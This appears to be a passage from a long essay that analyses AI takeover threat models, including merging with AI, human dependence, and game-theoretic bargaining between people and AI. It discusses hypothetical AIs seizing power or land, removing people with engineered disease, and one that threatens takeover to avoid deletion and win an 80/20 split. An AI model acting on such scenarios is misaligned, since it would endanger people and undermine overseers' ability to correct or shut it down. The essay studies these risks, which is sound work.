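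Critics objected that Hanson was using "descendant" as a metaphor, since AIs have no DNA. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, published on Overcoming Bias, he replied that it is a technical term in the general theory of Darwinian selection, where anything that causes similar later things has descendants. Even a pebble that knocks other pebbles along has them, though the line soon stops. He argues that the descendants most worth indulging inherit the most, need the most help, do the least harm to other descendants and are likely to spread widely. He believes that advanced AIs fit this description.

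One reader accepted the definition for the sake of argument but asked why anybody should care. Instinct and tradition taught people to love particular children, and widening the word to cover software does not make people feel the same love for software. Another reader thought that an AI whose brain and body worked nothing like ours would be a poor way of spreading creatures like ourselves.

Even if AIs are humanity's descendants, that doesn't mean they will protect people. The mestizo heirs who lived off the tribute of their grandmothers' people were also descendants in Hanson's sense. On his account, natural selection favours indulgence towards the young, but he gives no matching reason for the young to look after the old. His argument also holds only while human-level AIs do not yet exist. Once they live alongside people, which is the only time a conquest could happen, they would also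 be rivals, and he thinks evolution makes creatures wary of rivals.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds Hanson's position partly right. On his reading, Hanson thinks people fear future AIs more than future humans out of something like group prejudice. Hanson expects the AIs to be more like us than the pessimists say, because designers will fit them to human jobs and law will restrain them as it restrains people. He also expects future humans to be less like us, because values have always changed through competition and chance, with reason playing little part.

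Carlsmith thinks the claim about AIs needs more support. Training a system to do a job in the human economy does not show that it has human values, and laws against murder may not bind those who hold most of the physical power. (The colonists of Hispaniola had human values and lived under laws against murder.) *2012 Robin Hanson comment on Intelligence Explosion Evidence* includes a similar reply to Hanson, which is that if he expects AI values to stay close to ours, the disagreement becomes one about facts rather than philosophy.

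Carlsmith takes the claim about future humans more seriously. If ordinary change would turn our descendants into people whose world we would find worthless even after careful thought, then anyone who cares about the future has a reason to control it more, which is the opposite of what Hanson recommends. Yet Carlsmith is uneasy about controlling what later generations value, and thinks people who worry about AI should be too. Hanson points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not fix our values. Carlsmith answers that everyone is glad of the process that produced them, and that beings who valued suffering would be too. The better test is whether the Greeks would approve of our values after hearing our reasons. Aristotle, who defended slavery, might have changed his mind, but conquered peoples seldom get the chance to ask their conquerors for reasons.

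In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagines two ways AIs could succeed humanity. In the optimistic one, AIs resemble clever humans and live peacefully with people for a time. Some humans and AIs merge, and together they settle the galaxy, while other humans stay on Earth or die out gradually. The successors have their own art and political quarrels, and remember their human ancestors fondly. In the pessimistic one, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips, melting down the records of human history. It may not be conscious. Alexander expects something in between.

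He would accept a successor that is conscious, consists of separate individuals, and cares about art, science and philosophy. He is not confident that AI will meet these conditions. Consciousness might accompany only a few kinds of information processing, and music may be a by-product of how human brains happen to work.

Even if AIs passed all these tests, he would object to being replaced by force. He imagines a fleet of conscious aliens, more advanced than we are, on its way to kill humanity and take its resources. Almost everyone would still want to stop them. He thinks it would be strange to call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out his people. He puts the basic rights to life, liberty and property first, and thinks aliens who would violate them are not as superior as they suppose. He would be most willing to give way to AIs that did not want to replace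 people by force, which rules out any AI that had conquered people.

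## Could people merge with AI?

"Merging with AI" can mean at least three things. A device could connect a living brain to an AI system. Uploading would copy a person's mind into a computer. Or people and AI systems could come to depend on each other so closely, and people could pass the arrangement on to their children so reliably, that natural selection acted on each combination as if it were one organism.

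Most people who want to merge with AI hope to do it early enough to prevent a conflict with it, whereas Spaniards and Native Americans became kin during and after the fighting. After an AI takeover, the AI systems would decide whether to merge with people and on what terms.

### Connecting a brain to an AI

Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to make brain-computer interfaces, which connect the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it. At the company's first public presentation, in 2019, he argued that even a harmless AI would leave people behind, and that a fast connection between brain and computer would let them keep up. He thinks phones and computers already extend the mind but are limited by how slowly people type.

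Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, argued in his 2017 essay *The Merge* that if two species both want to dominate the planet and only one can, they will fight. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". In a passage quoted in Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, he says people could otherwise be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main one. Truthdig objects that a successful merge would also end the human species. Altman counted becoming close friends with a chatbot as a form of merging, but friends remain separate and could still fight, so a merge of that kind doesn't resolve his worry about conflict.

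Neuralink's first patient was Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down in a 2016 accident. The journalist Vance describes his January 2024 operation in *The Merge*, a cover story for LIFE magazine. A surgeon removed a circular piece of Arbaugh's skull, and a robot sewed threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. When Arbaugh tries to move, the electrodes record the firing of nearby neurons. Software works out which movement he intends and moves a cursor on his screen.

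Neuralink had more than 30 participants by November 2026, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (2026). American regulators had just allowed the company to start its first pivotal trial, a late-stage study whose results could support an application to sell the experimental implant. Neuralink has not said how long the trial will last. Other companies also run trials, and about a hundred people worldwide have an implanted interface, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026).

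Engineers measure the speed of these devices in bits per second, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. In October 2026 Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 bits per second for controlling a cursor, which it said beat most able-bodied people. According to ETV Bharat's Kannada report (2026), nobody has independently checked the comparison. Neuralink's own figure for an able-bodied person with a mouse is 8 to 10 bits per second, and some participants have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining movements of their ten fingers, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : 21 participants, des essais dans 4 pays, une voix rendue* (2026). The company credits the latest gains to software trained on more than 50,000 hours of its participants' recordings. The signals drift over time, so users have to recalibrate the system, which now takes some of them ten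 minutes a week instead of ten minutes a day.

Altman has since co-founded a rival, Merge Labs. In January 2026 it raised $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital and others, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026). OpenAI said in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that it invested because such interfaces would give anyone a natural way to interact with AI. Merge Labs hopes to use ultrasound, which bounces sound off moving red blood cells. Blood flow rises where neurons are busy, so the echoes show which parts of the brain are active. This could make surgery less drastic or unnecessary, but blood flow lags behind the neurons by a second or more, so the method seems better suited to reading a general state of mind than to rapid control.

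### Would a faster link be enough?

For a healthy person, 11.32 bits per second is slow. An hour of continuous use would convey about five kilobytes, or roughly two pages of plain text. Better electrodes may help less than Musk expects, because the brain may be the limit. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that people think and act at only about ten bits per second, even when typing fast or playing video games. That may be too low, since linguists who compared 17 languages put ordinary speech at about 39 bits per second. Computers exchange data with one another far faster than even the higher figure.

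The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related objection in *Superintelligence* (2014). People already take in nearly ten million bits per second through their eyes. The hard part is making sense of information, which occupies most of the brain, so a device that made people think much faster would have to take over most of the brain's work. That device would be an AI, and it would work just as well outside a skull. An AI without a human part would also avoid the surgery and the waiting, so it would probably win a race.

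The human share of a merged mind could also shrink quickly. Suppose the brain and the AI each do half of the thinking at first, and the AI's capacity doubles every year while the brain's stays the same. After ten years the brain does about one part in a thousand. A forecast by an enthusiast shows what this might be like, with the person supplying wishes and the AI doing almost everything else. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) explains why she joined Conduit, a company training models to turn thoughts into text using sensors outside the head. She imagines a morning in 2027 when a researcher glances at some charts, and software turns her vague reactions into instructions for AI agents. While the researcher makes coffee, an AI predicts that she may want an updated chart for a lunch meeting and sets an agent to work on it. Bashkansky calls the scene optimistic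 but highly plausible.

The human part of a merged mind could do little of the work and still have control. The head of a large company steers thousands of employees with a few decisions a day, but that works only when the employees understand the decisions and mostly carry them out. The AI part would likewise have to share the human part's goals, or at least defer to it. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this for very capable systems, and moving the system closer to the brain doesn't make it easier. Such a merge is therefore better described as a possible benefit of well-behaved AI than as a defence against misaligned AI.

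### Copying a mind into a computer

Uploading would avoid the slow link by moving the whole mind into a computer. In the usual proposal, technicians preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices, photograph them with electron microscopes, and trace every neuron and connection. A computer then simulates the network. If a mind depends only on the brain's pattern of activity and not on what the brain is made of, the simulation should think and remember as the person did.

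In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider objects that a person may not survive uploading. She argues against the view, held by many supporters of uploading, that a person is simply a pattern of information. The same pattern could run on two computers, and two people leading separate lives can't both be the original person. Leaving the brain intact during the scan wouldn't help. In the novel *Mindscan*, which Schneider discusses, the hero pays for a copy of his mind in an artificial body and wakes up still in his old one. A defender of uploading could add that the pattern must also follow an unbroken path through space and time. That would rule out duplicates, but it would also rule out uploads, because the information jumps from a brain to a computer somewhere else. Schneider also thinks nobody knows whether a computer could be conscious. If it could not, the copy would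 have no experiences.

Derek Parfit, another philosopher, argued in the 1980s that people should care about whether someone in the future has the right psychological links to them, such as their memories and intentions, rather than about survival in this strict sense. On his view, a conscious copy might be nearly as good as survival. People accept something much weaker when they take comfort in their children, who have none of their memories. But even a perfect copy would show only that a human mind can run as software, not that it can fuse with AI. The copy would still be a human mind, and other AI systems might be as foreign to it as they are to us.

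The evidence so far comes from much smaller brains. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. The diagram shows which neurons connect but leaves out much of what determines how they behave and how the connections change with learning. A simplified simulation built from it correctly predicted some of the neurons involved in tasting and feeding. Nobody has shown that such a simulation can preserve what a particular animal had learned. Success would be harder to judge with people, because a faithful copy would insist that it was conscious and that it was the original person, whether or not either was true.

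### How two microbes became one cell

The proposal that people and AI might become one organism is modeled on a partnership between two microbes that began about 1.5 to 2 billion years ago. The cells of all animals, plants and fungi descend from that partnership. One microbe was an archaeon, a single-celled organism that resembles a bacterium but belongs to a separate branch of life. The other was a bacterium that could use oxygen to get energy from food. Its descendants are the mitochondria, small bodies inside our cells that supply most of the cells' energy.

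The biologist Lynn Margulis made the most influential case that mitochondria descend from free-living bacteria (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026, *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*). Mitochondria have their own DNA, which in most animals forms a ring like that of bacteria. Their protein-making machinery also resembles that of bacteria, and new mitochondria form only when existing ones divide.

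Biologists disagree about how the archaeon and the bacterium came together. The two may have lived side by side, one feeding on the other's waste, or the archaeon may have swallowed the bacterium and failed to digest it. Once the bacteria lived inside, they could reach the next generation only when the host cell divided. A bacterium that weakened its host was therefore less likely to be passed on, and hosts with useful bacteria left more descendants. Copies of the bacterium's genes also entered the host's DNA. When the host could make a protein for the bacterium, the bacterium no longer needed its own copy of the gene and tended to lose it.

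This process went so far that no mitochondrion can now live on its own. A free-living bacterium usually has thousands of genes, whereas human mitochondria have 37, carried on the same DNA that geneticists used to trace the native mothers of Medellín. Genes in the cell's nucleus now code for more than a thousand kinds of protein that mitochondria need.

The two microbes could not interbreed, yet they fused more completely than any conquerors and conquered have. This counts against the claim that two sides must be able to have children together in order to fuse. The microbes were bound by reproducing together, in the same cell and at the same time. A mixed child can bind two families in a similar way by giving them a shared descendant, but that isn't the only way to create such a bond.

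The microbes still both stored their genes in DNA and read them with almost the same code, so a bacterial gene could work after it moved into the archaeon. Human cells and software have nothing similar in common. Such partnerships also seem to be extremely rare. Cells have swallowed other cells countless times, mostly to eat them, yet all known complex cells seem to descend from one partnership. A later one gave plants and algae the chloroplasts that capture sunlight. The origin of complex cells shows that very different organisms can fuse, but it also suggests that fusion is unlikely in any particular case.

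### Could people and AI become one organism?

Paul Rainey, an evolutionary biologist in Germany, and Michael Hochberg, of the University of Montpellier, asked in 2025 whether something similar could happen between people and AI. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, summarizes the early signs they point to. AI systems already influence whom people meet, which jobs they get and how they learn. People train AI, which then changes how people behave, and they increasingly rely on it for memory and decisions. Rainey and Hochberg describe a possible future in which humans would supply reproduction and energy while AI handled information.

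Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, added that the new partner can be "autogenic", meaning that it comes from the lineage itself rather than from outside, as AI comes from people. Such products can become independent to very different degrees. When a cell accidentally copies one of its genes, the extra copy remains part of the cell. Language began among people and every child learns it, but it has no interests of its own and can't exist without speakers. The facial tumours of Tasmanian devils began as cells in one animal's body, and now spread from devil to devil as a separate and deadly lineage. Something that starts as a part or a tool can therefore become a partner or an enemy, and Rainey thinks people may miss such a change in AI because they are used to seeing it as a tool.

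Rainey describes three ways it could happen. In the first, a few powerful AI systems endure and shape which people thrive. The systems do not reproduce, but developers retrain them, so improvements accumulate. He thinks current language models fit this description. Such systems would change human evolution without making a new individual. In the second, AI systems copy themselves, vary and evolve, and some lineages form lasting partnerships with people. The partners' interests might diverge, and each would then need ways to punish or avoid partners who cheated. In the third, parents pass AI systems on to their children. His example is a society whose institutions make sure that every child receives an AI derived from the ones its parents used. The AI need not be inside the body, as long as it reliably passes from parent to child.

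An evolutionary individual must vary, reproduce and pass on its organisation. A human-AI combination would qualify only if it did all three as a whole, not just if the person in it did.

| Condition | What it would require | How things stand |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Combinations differ in ways that affect how well they do | Partly met: people use AI very differently, but many millions share the same few models |
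| Reproduction | A combination produces new combinations | Not met: people have children and companies release new models, but neither depends on the other |
| Transmission | New combinations resemble the ones they came from | Barely met: parents pass on devices and accounts, but children can choose a different AI |

Transmission from parents to children is weak because companies usually send each improvement in a model to all their users at once. A family that finds a good way of using AI passes little of it to its own children, and its neighbours can copy it within weeks. Inventions usually spread this way, which leaves natural selection few inherited differences between families to act on.

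Businesses might meet the conditions sooner than families. Rainey points out that firms vary and compete but seldom produce offspring that resemble them. If an AI system held all of a firm's routines, knowledge and decisions, the firm's owners could copy the system to a new place and recruit new staff around it. The new firm would resemble its parent, and competition could favour the kinds of firm that multiplied fastest. Rainey expects that such firms would select, train and keep people who complied with the AI's routines. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) notes that he is setting out conditions, not predicting that anyone will meet them.

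### A game between a person, a machine and the world

Some researchers think people and AI already form another kind of unit. In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue that AI now takes part in people's attention and reasoning, so developers should design person and AI as a single thinking system instead of trying to restrain the AI from outside. They warn that people may lose skills and judgement if they delegate to AI carelessly. Their proposal could improve a chatbot that someone consults every day, but it offers little for AI systems that work without a person.

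One way to look for such a unit is to measure how much information the person's state gives about the machine's state. Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025) did this in *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, using a simulated game between a user, an AI system and the user's surroundings. They followed the complexity scientist David Krakauer and colleagues, who define an individual as a system that carries information from its past into its future, whether or not it reproduces.

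In the simulation each player is in one of two states. The user knows a task well or poorly, the machine has a strong or a weak model, and the surroundings are complex or simple. In each round the user chooses how to prompt the machine, and learns by trial and error which choices pay off. The players' next states are partly random, with odds that depend on their current ones. Hu-Bolz and Stovold set these odds and ran each version 50 times. They measured the connection between user and machine with a quantity called mutual information:

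I(S; M) = the sum, over all pairs of states *s* and *m*, of p(*s*, *m*) × log [p(*s*, *m*) / (p(*s*) p(*m*))]

Here p(*s*, *m*) is how often the user is in state *s* while the machine is in state *m*. If the two states are unrelated, the total is zero. If the user and the machine always match, and each state occurs half the time, the total is one bit (using base-2 logarithms), which means knowing one state reveals the other completely.

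When the machine strongly influenced the user but changed little itself, the mutual information stayed high and the whole system became more predictable. The researchers interpret this as the user and machine acting as a cohesive unit. In another version, which they call parasitic, the machine had almost no effect on the user and depended mostly on its own past. The mutual information rose briefly and fell again, and information flowed mainly from the user to the machine.

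These results follow largely from the model's settings, since a user whose next state depends heavily on the machine will come to reflect the machine's state. Two things can also share plenty of information without being one individual, as fishing boats and tides do. A parasite normally harms its host, but the parasitic version measures the direction of information flow, not harm. Hu-Bolz and Stovold say they have not yet calibrated the model with real data and plan user studies to do so. For now, it offers a way to measure how tightly a person and an AI are coupled, but no evidence about real people.

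### Who would be included, and who would be in charge?

The people with implants today are trial volunteers, mostly with severe paralysis, and surgery will put off many others. The founder of one rival company told Infobae that nobody really wants a hole in the head. If implants did come to protect people against AI, the first healthy people to get them would probably be rich or well connected. The noble marriages in Mexico similarly secured estates for families such as Isabel Moctezuma's but did little for the villages that paid those families tribute.

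Companies would have a lot of control over the AI part. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme* reports that in October 2026 Neuralink engineers built a feature for a patient who has lost his speech. He thinks the words "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and Grok, an AI made by another of Musk's companies, carries it out on the computer. OpenAI says it will work with Merge Labs on AI models, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI backs Merge Labs in $250m seed round led by Sam Altman*, so Altman has an interest in both companies. Patients have already suffered from depending on a company. Around 2020 the American firm Second Sight ran short of money and stopped supporting the implants that gave about 350 blind people limited vision.

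Uploads would be even more exposed, because whoever owned the computer could pause, copy or delete them. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson imagined an economy of uploads in which most workers are copies of fewer than a thousand people, chosen as the most productive, while everyone else leaves few or no copies. How well the copies lived would depend on whether the law recognised them as people, as only some societies did for the children of enslaved mothers.

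An evolutionary merger could include nearly everyone, but it gives the least assurance about who would be in charge. Rainey says that in every known case, the parts of a new individual gradually lost their independence. The archaeon's side became the nucleus, which holds most of the genes, while the bacterium became the mitochondria. He warns that the part best placed to coordinate the whole will run it, whichever part came first, and that people could end up in the position of the mitochondria. *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?*, a 2025 article from the Santa Fe Institute, also raises the possibility that humans would become components of something that AI coordinates. Hochberg calls such a change neither abnormal nor necessarily threatening, since losses of independence have often led to more complex and stable forms of life. That is true of the cell as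 a whole, but people who value their own choices would hardly call the mitochondria's position a success, even though mitochondria exist in enormous numbers. A merger on those terms resembles subjugation more than the fusion of Normans and English, because one side would supply labour and children while the other governed.

### Could any of this happen in time?

Nobody knows when AI systems might become able to take power, so we can only roughly compare that timing with progress on implants. Implants have advanced quickly since 2024, and a product for healthy people in the 2030s is conceivable. Bashkansky expects people to communicate with AI mainly through their thoughts within a couple of years, though she works for a company that hopes to make this happen. But an early device would give people a quicker way to instruct an AI, which is much less than Musk and Altman want. Such a device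 also wouldn't stop someone else from building a powerful AI with no human part.

Uploading would probably come later. Researchers already rely on AI to trace neurons through millions of images, and tracing a human brain would take vastly more of this work. AI systems that could do most of it, and work out how the traced neurons behave, might already be capable enough to be dangerous.

Evolution is slower still. Suppose that one kind of human-AI family starts as 1 per cent of the population, passes its AI only from parents to children, and raises 5 per cent more children than other families. These families would take about 94 generations, or well over two thousand years, to become half the population, because their ratio to other families starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of only 1.05 each generation. Even with 50 per cent more children, they would need about three centuries. AI-run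 firms could multiply much faster, but in Rainey's account it is the firms that would then evolve, and they would keep the people who fitted in.

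## Would dependence between people and AI protect people?

Dependence protects people only if AI systems need people, as the Spaniards in Mexico needed native farmers and miners. An AI that killed people would then lose something it wanted. If people instead need AI systems, as a town needs its water supply, the AI has no reason from that to keep anyone alive, and whoever controls it has an easy way to threaten people.

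A company and its customers need each other, but the company needs only customers who can offer something in return. If people had no money, labour or votes that anyone wanted, their need for the service would give the seller no reason to keep supplying it.

### What AI systems need from people now

AI still depends on human work for nearly everything physical. People mine the metals, run the power stations, and install and repair the computers. A few factories, most of them in Taiwan, make the most advanced chips, using machines that only one Dutch company can build. AI systems also lack legal standing and are their owners' property, so people have to sign the leases, open the bank accounts and apply for the permits.

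In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* (2026), the biophysicist Gregory Stock imagines a moderately clever AI that decides to make people its servants by letting them think it was their own idea. It would have them build power stations and chip factories, dig up rare earths (work he thinks too messy for robots), and put AI in charge of their weapons. He points out that people are already doing all this, and asks why such an AI would want to get rid of them.

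His question has a good answer only if robots can't take over the work. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein expect the human advantage in physical work to disappear fairly soon. They think people could keep some jobs longer, because data for training robots is scarce or because human hands can feel what they touch.

The number of suitable robots is still small. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in factories worldwide in 2024, but most repeat a few movements in a fixed place. Early in 2026 the research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers had shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots, which are meant for varied work, during 2025. If shipments doubled every year, the total shipped by the end of 2035 would be about 27 million, under 1 per cent of a world workforce of some 3.6 billion.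 If they tripled every year, it would be more than a billion. A few years of sales data aren't enough to tell which projection is closer to what will happen.

An AI also wouldn't have to replace the whole workforce, only the workers in the mines, factories and power stations that supply it, and the robots that replaced them could help to make more robots. So this kind of dependence probably protects people for years, perhaps decades, but a patient AI could wait for it to end.

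### Comparative advantage and the cost of keeping a person

Economists have a reason to think people could stay useful even to an AI that did everything better. Salib and Goldstein explain it with a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still hires an accountant who needs a full hour and charges $300, because doing the taxes herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings. The accountant has a comparative advantage in taxes, which means she gives up less than the lawyer does by spending time on them.

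The same can hold for an AI. Suppose an AI can do either $1,000 worth of research or ten repairs in a day, while a person can do four repairs and no useful research. Each repair the AI makes takes time it could have used for $100 worth of research. A person who makes four repairs therefore frees the AI to do $400 more research, so the AI gains by hiring that person at any wage below $400 a day. If the person can live on $50 a day, any wage between $50 and $400 benefits both.

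This works only if keeping the person uses up little that the AI could use itself. Suppose that the land and power that support one person could run half a machine. Keeping the person then costs the AI $500 of research a day and saves it $400, so the AI does better without the person. In general, keeping a person pays only if

*h*/*r* > *u*

where *h* is how many repairs the person makes in a day, *r* is how many a machine makes, and *u* is how many machines the person's upkeep could run. In the example, *h*/*r* is 0.4 and *u* is 0.5. Making the machine better at research changes nothing, because the value of the person's work and the cost of the upkeep rise together. Making it better at repairs does matter. If it could make 100 a day, the person would save the AI only $40.

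Salib and Goldstein recognise this limit. If AI systems run short of energy, which people also need, they would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve. Trade could last a very long time if the shortage is instead of specialised chips, which people don't need to survive. Comparative advantage does not guarantee survival, however. Horses still had a comparative advantage in some kinds of hauling after tractors arrived, but on most farms that work no longer covered the cost of their feed.

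### Would an AI settle instead of fighting?

An AI with no use for people might still leave them something if taking everything meant a damaging fight. Matthew Barnett, who expects AI systems to press for legal rights and trade within existing institutions, argued for this in the comments on Leong's *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024), a post sharing a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung. Many social scientists think war usually wastes resources that the two sides could have divided. Barnett points out that their models already assume the sides want different things, so he sees a difference in values between people and AI as no reason to expect war. He argues that countries often leave weaker neighbours alone because conquest is expensive and risky. Dung replied that a single, capable agent with no concern for others would probably try to take control anyway.

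Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, sets out the standard model behind Barnett's view. Two sides want the same pot of resources, which counts as 1. One side wins a war with probability *p*, and the war destroys a fraction *d* of the pot. If the AI is the first side, it can expect *p*(1 − *d*) from a war, and people can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Both sides do better with a settlement if the AI's share lies between

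*p*(1 − *d*) and 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)

(Goldstein gives the upper end as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), but that is the least people would accept, not the most the AI could get.) The gap between the two ends is always *d*, so if war would destroy anything, some deal is better for both sides than fighting. If the AI has a 90 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the pot, people would be better off with any share over 8 per cent than with war, and the AI could give them up to 28 per cent without doing worse than it would by fighting.

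*Agenda*, a proposal for ways to trade with partly misaligned AIs, describes such a deal from the AI's side. An AI with about a 20 per cent chance of taking over tells its developers so, and offers not to try if they don't delete it and agree to split things 80/20. The developers might then reveal defences that cut its chances to 5 per cent, which would shrink the AI's share.

The same formula shows the problem with relying on a settlement. When the AI is sure to win, *p* is 1 and the most people can get is *d*. If they demanded more than the AI would lose by removing them, the AI would do better to remove them. That loss might be small, since an engineered disease, poisoned water or a ruined harvest would take far fewer resources than people need to live on. Barnett is right that the model still works when one side is much stronger, but in that case it predicts a settlement that leaves the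 weaker side almost nothing.

Land is one measure of how much people would need. Bangladesh, the most densely populated large country, has about 1,300 people per square kilometre. At that density, the world's 8.3 billion people would need about 6.4 million square kilometres, just under 5 per cent of the roughly 130 million outside Antarctica. Each person would have about 770 square metres for everything, including food.

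That estimate favors the AI in several ways. Much of Bangladesh is river delta that yields two or three harvests a year, yet the country still imports much of its wheat, cooking oil and fuel, and most of its people are poor by Western standards. Farming alone takes up about a third of the world's land, about seven times as much per person as the estimate allows for all purposes. Making food in factories could reduce the land needed, but it would take energy.

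The same land could supply an AI with power. A solar farm yields very roughly ten watts per square metre, averaged over the year, so one person's 770 square metres would give about 7.7 kilowatts, enough to run four or five of today's large AI chips with their cooling. If power were scarce, the AI would gain from leaving that land to the person only if the person's work were worth more to it than the work of four or five chips.

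Barnett is content with a future in which people receive less than 1 per cent of the world's income but live well. They couldn't live well on 1 per cent of what exists today. On 1 per cent of today's land, they would live at about 6,400 to the square kilometre, the density of a large city, with no room for fields. For people to keep their present income on a 1 per cent share, the economy would have to grow a hundredfold, which would take about 18 years at 30 per cent a year or more than 150 at 3 per cent. People would have to live through that period, when they and the AI would compete most directly for land and power.

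People could try to give an AI more to lose by removing them. Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand", a system that would automatically destroy things the AI valued if it took over. The threatened loss would have to matter to the AI about as much as the land and power that people needed, and even the world's nuclear weapons might not be enough against an AI with copies in many places. Many of the targets would be power stations and factories that people also rely on.

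### Why a settlement might fail

People and AI may fail to reach a settlement even when one would suit both. Goldstein thinks three common causes of war would be unusually strong between them.

The first is disagreement about who would win. AI capabilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought such a war before, and many people may assume that machines will always obey. In the comments under Leong's post, Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, gave the example of an AI that puts its chance of winning at 99 per cent while people put their own at 50 per cent. If war would destroy a fifth of what the two sides were dividing, the AI would insist on at least 79 per cent of the total and people on at least 40 per cent. Both demands could be met only if the two sides expected war to destroy at least about a third. Barnett agreed that people might misjudge their chances but thought such a war was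 well short of certain, since irrational human beings already live in peace most of the time. Dai answered that people have centuries of evidence about wars between humans but none about wars with AI.

Another cause is a change in power. Suppose the AI's chance of winning is 50 per cent this year and will be 90 per cent later. With the same losses as before, people could expect 40 per cent of everything from fighting now, but no more than 28 per cent from a settlement once the AI is stronger. Unless the AI gives them a great deal in the meantime, they have a reason to attack first, and the AI has a reason to expect an attack. Goldstein compares this to Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, before Iraq could build a weapon. An agreement about an off switch for the AI would be especially hard to reach, because the agreement itself would change who was stronger. The Spaniards'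 treaties with the Tlaxcalans did not outlast such a change in power.

The third problem would arise once fighting began. Human armies sometimes limit a war by sparing cities, civilians or prisoners, partly because they want the same treatment. Goldstein points out that AI systems may have no cities or civilians to spare, and that their data centres may stand inside human cities. A war could then become total even if neither side wanted that.

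He suggests measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and making AI systems more like people. He also considers giving AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, or seats in democratic institutions. Limiting growth would help most because it addresses the change in power, but it works only while people can still enforce the limit.

One reader of the forum version of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* thought it unlikely that either people or AI systems would act as a united party. Goldstein replied that his argument needs only one AI, or several acting together, with enough power to compete with states. Another reader expected AI to be more like a hurricane or an asteroid than a rival, which would make negotiation impossible. That seems too strong, since AI systems already bargain in ordinary language, but an AI that can bargain might still have no reason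 to keep its word.

### Would legal rights make peace pay?

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which companies already have. Under present law, they argue, an owner can delete or retrain a misaligned AI at will, so the AI has good reason to attack first, and people who foresee this have good reason to shut it down quickly. A contract not to fight wouldn't help, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it. But courts could enforce ordinary bargains, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine.

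They illustrate this with invented payoffs. Without contracts, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks. A side that attacks an unprepared opponent gets 5,000, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. Attacking gives a higher payoff whatever the other side does, so both attack. With contracts, each trade gives each side 3, and they can trade repeatedly. After 1,667 trades, each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

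| | AI attacks | AI keeps trading |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI nothing |
| **People keep trading** | People nothing, AI 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Peace is now the best outcome for both sides, but mutual attack is also stable, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing otherwise. Legal rights would therefore have to give each side reason to believe that the other expects peace, which brings back the problems of trust that Goldstein describes.

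The result also depends on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means counting later gains for less than present ones, and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds. That is true only if the discount is small. If a side counts each trade for 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3,000 to it, which is less than it would gain by attacking. Trade is worth more than attacking only if the discount is below 0.06 per cent a round. With one trade a day, that is about 20 per cent a year, and a patient AI might easily discount by less. But the risk that the other side will attack has the same effect as a discount, and so does the chance that the AI will soon need nothing from people.

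Salib and Goldstein offer some evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less violence between the two groups. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But neither side in these cases could expect to replace the other's work completely. Salib and Goldstein say their argument applies to AI systems of moderate power, which have something to fear from a fight. They would deny AI systems the rights to improve themselves, reproduce or keep secrets, because systems with those rights could quickly become too strong to need a bargain.

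Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, argues that AI systems with legal ways to pursue their goals would have less reason to deceive people or escape, and that strict control could make relations with them steadily more dangerous. His proposal would work best while AI systems are still weak enough to need the law's protection. Once they were strong, the law might no longer protect people.

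One hopeful answer is that AI systems would respect human property because each of them will also become obsolete one day, and none will want robbing the obsolete to become a custom. But people have often respected property among themselves while denying the same protection to others. English colonists in Virginia defended one another's titles to land they had taken from native people, and taking it did not make them feel that their own titles were insecure.

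### Bees, cattle and cats

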